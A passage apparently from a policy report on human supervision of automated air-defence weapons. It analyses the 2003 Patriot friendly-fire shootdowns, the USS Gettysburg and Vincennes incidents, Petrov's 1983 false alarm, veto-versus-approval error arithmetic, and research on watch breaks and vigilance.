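A supervisor who lets a doubtful shot proceed may therefore be making a sensible judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, a commentary on the law of war, points out that armed forces will adopt autonomous weapons because the weapons process information faster and more accurately than people do. A supervisor inclined to veto a shot has the same reasons to doubt their own judgement, and those reasons grow stronger as the weapon becomes more accurate. The calculation above supports this doubt, because a larger share of vetoes will be wrong unless the supervisor improves along with the weapon.

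Blame can raise the threshold for a veto above what the lives at stake would justify. Amoroso and colleagues note that people who override a machine take the blame if they are wrong, while those who accept its advice can blame the machine. The Lieber Institute commentary proposes holding people responsible for harmful interventions unless the circumstances justified them. That exception matters because a supervisor with a well-founded doubt will still often be wrong.

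### Weapons that can wait

People often have more time to decide in an attack than in missile defence. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time, as when a missile is minutes away, from an induced one, which commanders create by making people keep up with the machine. Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's reported use of AI systems to recommend bombing targets in Gaza. These systems kept a human in the loop, since people had to approve each target. Anonymous sources told the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* that automation had increased the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. At that rate, checking each target for ten minutes would take about 17 hours of work a day, which three officers could share.

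One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender had marked, just to confirm that the target was a man. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of its errors and rejected 5 per cent of its correct recommendations, two thirds of their rejections would be right. There is little reason to think that a 20-second check of someone's sex could achieve this. A longer check would not have delayed the interception of an incoming missile.

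A supervisor who wrongly stops an attack often loses only time, because the force can check the target and strike later. When B is small and the attack might kill civilians, even modest doubt justifies a veto. But a loitering munition may run out of power while someone checks, and a tank about to fire on friendly troops is as urgent a target as some missiles. For less urgent targets, a force can lengthen the veto window by making the munition circle until a supervisor has had time to look, if it accepts that some targets will get away.

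## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. These events prompted General Vane's question about how to keep a crew vigilant. They also show in unusual detail what real crews saw and did before a highly automated weapon hit the wrong target. The public record has gaps because the Army's inquiry reports and the full report of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, are classified.

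### The RAF Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's signals. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them.

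Patriot sent the aircraft an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The rules of engagement let the battery defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so the crew fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or the way the Army operated it. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, rather than the threat Iraq was known to pose. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. All nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged in the war were ballistic, so a crew that knew what Iraq was likely to fire would have had good reason to doubt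 an anti-radiation symbol.

The missing IFF reply had several causes. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled all of the aircraft's IFF. The airmen didn't know that they needed to use the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF.

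The inquiry also says that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from higher command, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore knew less about the surrounding air traffic, and the inquiry thought that fuller information would probably have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly.

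It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not name a mode. The Defense Science Board (2005) describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, but neither states which mode this battery was using. If the crew had to authorise the shot, they were in the loop and wrongly approved it, rather than missing a chance to veto it, and the Tornado would not have been shot down if they had done nothing.

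Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry says about one minute, and adds that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting could therefore have saved the aircraft even if the crew never identified it. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a decision time of less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because Hawley mentions his only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The two figures may also count from different moments. On the earlier estimates, a minute would almost always be enough for an alert supervisor, but ten seconds usually would not.

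According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command announced in May 2004 that the Tornado's failed IFF had caused the misidentification and that it had found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes because they did too little to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

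Reported dates for the shootdowns vary mainly because of time zones. The British inquiry timed the loss of the Tornado at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The same three-hour difference explains why the second shootdown appears under both 2 and 3 April. A user-supplied record, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, puts it at 00:45 local time on 3 April, or 21:45 on 2 April by the British inquiry's clock. Flight International's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* uses one date in its heading and the other in its table.

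### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted him, according to a copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the jet.

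The pilot fired this shot, so no Patriot supervisor could have vetoed it. But a supervisor might have prevented it by noticing that the radar was treating a friendly jet as a threat. Misidentifying an aircraft can therefore do harm even if the battery never fires, and a veto that applies only to launches can't prevent that harm.

### The Navy F/A-18

Before the invasion, Patriot crews were already seeing missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station, describes the weeks Riggs spent with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Once, soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

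According to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had also experienced false tracks before the war, but units supporting the Marines in Kuwait did not hear about it. Raytheon's trainer with the battalion could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to give crews a chance to check each target again before firing. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. If a target was already waiting, the order to bring a launcher to ready would fire a missile, even though it sounded like an order to prepare.

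On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when they passed near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. Combined with the accounts by Hawley, Riggs and NBC News, it gives this sequence:

1. A Patriot battery took White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre.
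2. The command centre designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, Echo Battery, which was closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target.
4. The command centre ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready.
5. Echo's launchers fired two missiles.
6. White radioed that he could see them and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds.

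The two batteries and the command centre reinforced one another's belief that the missile was real. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed if the same fault had misled both radars. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, which could affect several batteries at once.

It is also unclear whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, only wanted to prepare the launchers and either did not know or did not remember that Echo was in automatic mode. But according to Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, the staff had to launch a missile quickly to intercept the Iraqi one and violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the director did not realise that the order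 would start an engagement, but if the director did intend to fire, the error was believing that the missile was real.

It is also uncertain what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the crews misidentified the jet itself, and Hawley gave the same account in 2007. A decade later he wrote that the radar track was false and there had been no missile. In this account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker to find the target and locked on to White's jet, which happened to be nearby.

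The difference affects whether a careful crew could have caught the mistake. Riggs's sources said that an operator could press a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or only as fast as an aircraft, but that Echo's missiles launched before anyone could check. If the system was tracking the jet itself, the jet's speed might well have exposed the mistake. But a false track produced by interference could have shown a missile's speed, and the crew would then have needed some other reason to doubt it.

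Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, held fire. According to Riggs, the other F/A-18 changed on Alpha's display from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and they had more time because they were further from the front. The next day, Echo's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command centre. Echo had permission to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

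These two cases suggest that Patriot crews could reject a false track when they had time or had recently seen the system fail. The evidence is weak, because Riggs had left the battalion before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for these events. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

### Which steps of the veto failed

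Both crews saw the track that led to the shot. The table applies the four steps of a successful veto to each case.

| Step | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the engagement | Succeeded | Everyone saw the track, but the director may not have realised that the order would start an engagement |
| Recognise it as wrong | Failed | Failed |
| Decide to stop it in time | Not reached; the crew had about a minute, or under ten seconds by Hawley's figure | Not reached; after launch, less than ten seconds remained |
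| Have the stop take effect | Not reached | Not reached; no account mentions an attempt to abort |

In both cases the crews failed to recognise the error, and paying closer attention to the screen would have helped little. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and no IFF reply, and had been trained to trust the system. Suppose they therefore had a 10 per cent chance of recognising the error, and that every other step, including noticing, would have succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Their veto would then have worked 8.6 per cent of the time, and perfect noticing would have raised that to only 9 per cent.

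If the tactical director did not know that Echo was in automatic mode, there was also a failure at the first step. The director, busy responding to what looked like an attack, had lost track of what the weapon would do next. Psychologists call this mode confusion, and it differs from the lapses of vigilance studied in laboratories. A clear warning that Echo would fire as soon as its launchers were ready would have helped more than a better-rested officer.

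Vigilance could still have mattered before the missile symbols appeared. The Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile only when it began to descend, so a crew that had been following it might have seen its classification change from aircraft to missile, as Alpha's crew did with the other F/A-18. Such a change is a good reason to doubt the new classification. It is unclear from the published summary whether the Tornado was on the crew's display before its descent, or whether anyone was watching it.

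Both shootdowns also happened between midnight and 3 a.m. local time, within the hours when the NORAD operators' detection declined. Tiredness may have made the crews less willing to question the display. But the published accounts do not record how long anyone had been on watch, so they cannot be used to test for a vigilance decrement.

### Vane's complaint and the Army's diagnosis

General Vane commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that he complained of operators' "lack of vigilance", "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and "absolute trust in automation". Only the first is about staying alert. The other two describe people who look at the screen but do not understand it or do not question it, which fits both shootdowns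 better.

His description of almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic also does not fit the night of 2 April well. Riggs describes crews on high alert, with intelligence briefings that had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads near Karbala. Their screens had been showing false missiles for weeks. Echo's crew seems to have been ready for an attack and to have believed one had come.

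During the summer and autumn of 2004, the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and observed Patriot training. Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. They called the first cause "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, much the practice Bainbridge had criticised. Nobody had worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

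Several later failures made this worse. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not account for it. The Army also relied on rote drills and put inexperienced people in key positions. By the time the war began, crews were likely to rely too heavily on the machine, which Hawley calls "automation misuse". His term includes poor monitoring, so he does not rule out vigilance as a cause. But he attributes poor monitoring to how the Army had designed the system and trained its crews, rather than to a flaw in the people on duty.

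The laboratory's diagnosis explains more of the known facts than Vane's first complaint does, but doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Vane had asked how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, and did not want another step-by-step examination of the incidents. The laboratory therefore didn't try to work out what each operator looked at or believed. Hawley also had a view before he began, having warned in 1992 that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble. An Army investigator later told him that everything that happened had been predicted in his old paper. Hawley claims less, writing that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than when or how often they will make them.

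The Defense Science Board's investigation, which finished in June 2004 before the laboratory had reported, supports much of his diagnosis. It identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic protocol, its displays and its software suited heavy missile attacks, not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered the missiles it engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

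Neither the Board's summary nor the British list of contributory factors mentions inattentive crews. This is only modest evidence that inattention played no part, since both documents summarise longer reports. The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The same habit of firing quickly may have helped them do this.

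### The disputed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, the board decided there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. He considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how clear an event was beforehand once its outcome is known. The crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged them to do, and he doubts the launch crew knew they had hit a friendly jet.

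The short time available supports him. White's father said that the missiles reached the jet less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. Under the earlier assumptions, even an alert supervisor with reason to doubt the track would usually take longer than that to decide. Alpha's officers showed that restraint was possible that night, but they had more time and had not yet fired.

The director might still deserve some blame for what happened before the launch. Central Command found that staff violated the procedures for bringing launchers to ready, though its public summary does not specify which procedures or why. If the director knew that Echo was in automatic mode and ignored a required check, Hawley's defence would be weaker.

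Probably no one received the reprimand. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The head of Central Command had ordered a review of the findings. The review may have rejected the Army board's recommendation, but this is not in either account.

### How much the error rate can tell us

Patriot's error rate of two in 11 engagements has the very wide confidence interval given earlier, and even that interval is valid only if the engagements were independent and came from a stable process. They were not a random sample, since nine were responses to missiles that Iraq chose to fire, and both errors happened in the first two weeks of one war, with the same software and training.

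The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired, though that number would have had little effect on the danger to friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 per cent of engagements, and if Iraq had fired none, they would have been 100 per cent.

Comparing the shootdowns with the number of flights gives a better estimate of the danger to pilots. The Defense Science Board counts 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. With only two shootdowns, the 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 169,000 to one in 5,700. The Board adds that, with some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small chance of error each time could produce a few shootdowns.

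The same figures show why a missile symbol deserved some doubt. Patriot engaged nine real missiles during the period of those 41,000 flights. If the system had mislabelled one flight in about 4,500 as a missile, half of the missile symbols would have been false. Crews could have known this only if someone had told them how rare real missiles were and how often the software was wrong.

These figures don't measure how often crews stopped a wrong shot. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and all but a few ended without a launch. In some cases a person intervened, as when the Raytheon employee shouted or when Alpha's officers waited. In others the launchers may have been on standby, or the track may have vanished before the system could engage it. Without knowing how many false tracks would have led to a shot if no one had intervened, we can't tell what fraction of wrong engagements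 the crews stopped.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force took control over Patriot firing after the second shootdown, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it still held engagement authority for every shot. An officer who can see the whole airspace is more likely than an isolated crew to know that a friendly jet is returning to base. But the battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its headquarters, so this rule would have protected the jet only by forbidding the battery to fire when it could not get permission.

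Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a change to the weapon itself, called Weapon Safe. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. In this report's terms, it moves Patriot from on-the-loop back to in-the-loop control.

Weapon Safe prevents unintended shots by requiring someone to approve them, so it might well have saved the F/A-18 if the tactical director only meant to prepare the launchers. Echo's crew might also have used the time before approval to check the target's speed. Weapon Safe would have been much less likely to save the Tornado, because an approval step does not help a crew recognise a false label. The Patriot crew believed the aircraft was a missile and would probably have approved the shot.

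Other changes addressed recognition more directly. The Army began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. New software, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in the war. The Army also tried a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy ships, to give decisions to a larger team with a better view of the airspace than two people in a van. The head of Britain's RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

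According to Hawley, when the Army tested the new software and the coordination centre in 2006, crews still made mistakes like those of the war far too often. They had completed the training events but hadn't reached the required standard. His team later worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a course built around repeated practice with expert feedback, which had good results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important than the equipment.

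In 2017 Hawley still considered many of the problems unfixed. He credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. But training had not become much longer, most of the new material had been added to old courses, and operators moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of software upgrades, crews still made the kinds of errors seen in 2003, especially when events departed from the script in ways they had not trained for.

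## Cases in which people made the decision themselves

Giving people the decision to fire, as the Army did with Patriot after 2003, prevents shots nobody meant to take. It helps much less when an attentive crew believes an incorrect target label.

In the earlier example based on the Tornado, the crew had a 10 per cent chance of recognising the error and a 95 per cent chance of success at each other step. If the crew can only veto shots, about 91 per cent of wrong shots go ahead. If the crew must approve each shot and the chances stay the same, about 77 per cent go ahead. The improvement of 14 percentage points comes entirely from approvals that the crew fails to give or gives too late. The same lapses would block 14 per cent of correct shots.

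### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. A second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's captain had decided to fire, so a human was in the loop.

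The Navy released its investigation a year later. The official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up and persisting when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

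The watch had been busy. The strike group had spent several hours defending itself against Houthi missiles and drones, according to Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. Gettysburg commanded the group's air defence, but its officers had not helped plan that night's air strikes on Yemen. The team in its combat information centre, where the crew runs a battle, did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. The Houthis then responded sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The captain told investigators that this had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern, according to Marine Corps Times.

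As the jets headed back, a new team was taking over the watch. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the captain fired. The cruiser's IFF malfunctioned, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. By the time the jets neared the carrier, the team held several false beliefs.

| What the team believed | What was true | What contributed to the error |
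|---|---|---|
| All friendly aircraft had landed | At least three were still in the air | A poorly understood return plan and unacknowledged messages |
| IFF and the data link were working | IFF had failed, and the link had been unreliable for weeks | Nobody had told the new team about the IFF fault |
| Two unknown contacts were anti-ship missiles | They were returning F/A-18s | Both beliefs above, and hours of real attacks |

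The false belief about IFF mattered a great deal, because a missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment works. Suppose one unknown contact in six is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft, a working IFF system gets a reply from 95 per cent of friendly aircraft, and missiles never reply. A missing reply then raises the chance that the contact is a missile from 17 to 80 per cent. If the system is broken, the chance stays at 17 per cent. A team that also thinks every friendly aircraft has landed will be even more confident that the contact is a missile.

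Investigators did not accept that these faults made the mistake unavoidable. The Washington Times (2025) quotes their finding that "multiple data points" should have marked the jets as friendly. They judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they criticised people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping doubts to themselves and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy redacted the report heavily, so outsiders can't fully check how strong the contrary evidence was. But over-reliance on a display is also the weakness investigators found in the Patriot crews, and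 here it led a person to order a wrong shot.

### Why nobody stopped the second missile

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC. At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that others had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Some calls to cease fire went out, but people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

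Investigators concluded that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The admiral and his staff were in much the same position as a supervisor on the loop, except that they had to veto another officer's decision, not a machine's. They had at most a minute between the first warning and the second launch. By the earlier estimates, a minute is enough for one alert person with a stop key, but this order had to pass by voice from one ship to another while people were still working out what had happened.

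Investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. This finding is more plausible for the hours before the first launch than for the minute after it. In those hours, someone could have told the new watch that IFF was down, or checked how many jets were still flying.

The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, and the published accounts don't explain why. If a member of the crew recognised the aircraft, or a cease-fire call finally got through, human judgement prevented a third wrong shot. But the crew may not have finished preparing the engagement. Without an explanation, the third jet can't be counted as either a success or a failure in estimates of how often people catch such errors.

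### Fatigue, training and equipment

Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch team to understand the situation, and Business Insider reports that they named crew fatigue as a possible factor. The shots were fired in the early hours of the morning, as in both Patriot shootdowns. But a long, dull watch can't explain much here, since the operators had only just taken over from people who had been at their screens for hours, and the new shift did not know what was broken.

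Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of Navy refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. An official from the strike group told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

The Aviationist's account of the IFF fault is hard to reconcile with its statement that no mechanical failures contributed. Investigators listed the deficient IFF among the circumstances of the decision, and Navy officials told TWZ that they had since found the underlying IFF problem across the surface fleet, not only on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system the cruiser uses to track and engage targets. A working IFF system would probably have saved the jet, but the crew might also have avoided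 shooting it down if they had known the system was broken.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though the system's data were largely right. All 290 people on board the airliner died. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared.

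Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's formal investigation, which found that the ship's recorded data conflicted with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. Crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas and attached it to the airliner. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an F-14 then led some of the crew to distort what they read. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

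The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him but still decided to fire. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

Fogarty concluded that the Vincennes's captain had acted prudently on the information he had received. The Gettysburg investigators reached the opposite conclusion about that ship's captain, partly because they held him responsible for information he could have obtained. Both captains fired because they thought an attack was under way, and both had colleagues with information suggesting otherwise.

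Vincennes is the stronger evidence against the idea that a human decision can only add safety. The Patriot crews accepted a false label from the machine, but the people on Vincennes had mostly accurate data and wrongly concluded that they were under attack. An automatic system using the recorded height and code might not have fired, depending on its rules for engaging targets. More modern equipment does not remove the risk. Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*, yet its crew also mistook a routine flight for an attack.

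### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Late on 1 March 2026, Eastern time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected and survived. CENTCOM said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had hit the jets by mistake and that the cause was still under investigation (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*).

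Press reports have since attributed the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. CENTCOM's wording could describe either a fighter on an air-defence patrol or a missile battery on the ground, so it does not confirm those reports. If a pilot fired, a person chose to attack the friendly jets with no automatic mode involved. If a ground battery fired, it would matter whether its crew approved the shots or failed to veto them. The case is firm evidence of fratricide, but it cannot show how a human decision failed until investigators publish who identified the jets and what they had seen.

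### Stanislav Petrov

Some people have refused to believe a false warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring Soviet satellite data for signs of an American nuclear attack. The system reported one missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. Ground radars detected no missiles in the minutes that followed, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

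Petrov said in interviews many years later that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new, and he knew it well enough not to trust it fully. But he said he had never been certain.

Petrov made his judgement after hours in which nothing had happened, but his case provides little evidence about vigilance. A siren sounded and a large screen lit up with a launch warning, so he could hardly have missed it. The difficult step was recognising whether the warning was real, and there he had advantages that the other crews lacked. Unlike the Patriot crews, he did not fully trust his system. He also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the warning did not fit it. The crews of Gettysburg and Vincennes were already under attack and expected more.

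Petrov had no authority to launch or stop a missile. His job was to assess and report the warning, and others would have decided how to respond. The common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

His case shows that a person can reject a convincing machine error under extreme pressure, but not how often people would. By the formula used earlier for errors that supervisors catch, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 95 per cent. His best argument would also have pointed towards a real attack if the fault had produced 200 false launches, and it would have led him to dismiss a genuine attack that opened with five missiles.

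### Why these cases give no error rate

Even when no weapon fires automatically, alert people still misidentify aircraft, fail to pass on what they know, and keep believing a mistaken account after someone questions it. An approval step gives them a chance to ask for more evidence. The crews of Gettysburg and Vincennes had that chance and fired anyway, because they thought they already knew what the target was.

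Accident inquiries leave out the crews who checked again and held fire, so we can't conclude from them that requiring human approval is no safer than giving people a veto. Petrov's success became famous because the stakes were enormous.

The failures are also hard to count, and treating each shot as a separate error would exaggerate the amount of evidence. Gettysburg fired two missiles because of one false picture of what was in the sky, and if a single Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three F-15Es, one mistaken belief may have caused all three losses.

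Even complete records could mislead, because forces choose between automatic fire and human approval according to the threat. Suppose a force uses automatic fire only during missile raids, when one target in 1,000 is friendly, and requires approval in mixed airspace, where one in ten is. If crews stop half of the wrong shots in both settings, one in 2,000 automatic engagements will hit a friendly aircraft, compared with one in 20 of those that need approval. Approval would look 100 times more dangerous, although the crews were equally good at catching errors. In a fair comparison, researchers would randomly assign similar crews to approve or veto shots in the same simulated raids, with the same false labels. They would count both the correct shots the crews blocked and the wrong ones they allowed.

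## Watch limits, crew rotation and second observers

A force can try to improve supervision without changing the weapon by shortening watches, rotating crews more often or adding a second observer. Breaks have good experimental support, but they mainly help a supervisor notice an engagement. A second observer could also help the crew recognise when an engagement is wrong, but the conditions for this are hard to meet in a small control station.

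### Breaks and shorter spells

Mackworth found that a half-hour rest restored detection, and later experiments tested shorter breaks. In a 1963 experiment described by See, Bergum and Lehr had National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss watch a ring of 20 lights that came on in sequence and report when one failed to light. Trainees who rested for ten minutes after every half-hour kept detecting failures at a high, nearly constant rate for 90 minutes, while the detection rate of those who worked without breaks declined in the usual way.

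Breaks also helped factory inspectors in a 1959 study by Colquhoun. Those who had a five-minute break after half an hour missed an average of 9.9 defects in the next half-hour, while those who carried on missed 44.1. Like a weapon's supervisor, they worked at a pace set by a machine, but defects on a production line are far more common than wrong engagements.

Very short breaks may not be enough. In 2014 Ross and colleagues gave people one-minute breaks 20 and 30 minutes into a 40-minute task. The first break partly restored their ability to tell signals from non-signals, but the second did not.

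Observers can spend a break from watching on other work. See recommends that sentries watch for half an hour and then either take five minutes off or do half an hour of different work. What people look at during a break may not matter much either. In an experiment whose data McGarry and colleagues used, people looked at pictures of either nature or cities for nearly six minutes, and the type of picture made no significant difference. But a supervisor who returns from a demanding job may need time to settle. In a 1993 experiment that See describes, people who switched from two monitoring tasks to one initially did worse than people who had only one throughout, but they caught up by the end of the session.

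Breaks can restore only the performance a supervisor has lost during the watch. In the best of the early laboratory curves, that loss was about an eighth of the chance of a successful veto. Breaks don't help supervisors catch the signals that even a fresh observer misses.

### Rules on watch length

Civil aviation has turned some of this research into rules. Under the European Union's 2015 aviation security regulation, people who screen cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least 10. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. This is consistent with Buser and colleagues' finding that screeners' detection fell over time only when bags came quickly, though the 20-minute limit is stricter than their results require.

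Sharpe and Tyndall write in *Designing for human attention* that air traffic controllers also have break rules, and that the timing of the breaks is based on vigilance research. Their essay gives no interval and names no rule, so it is weak evidence of what controllers do in practice.

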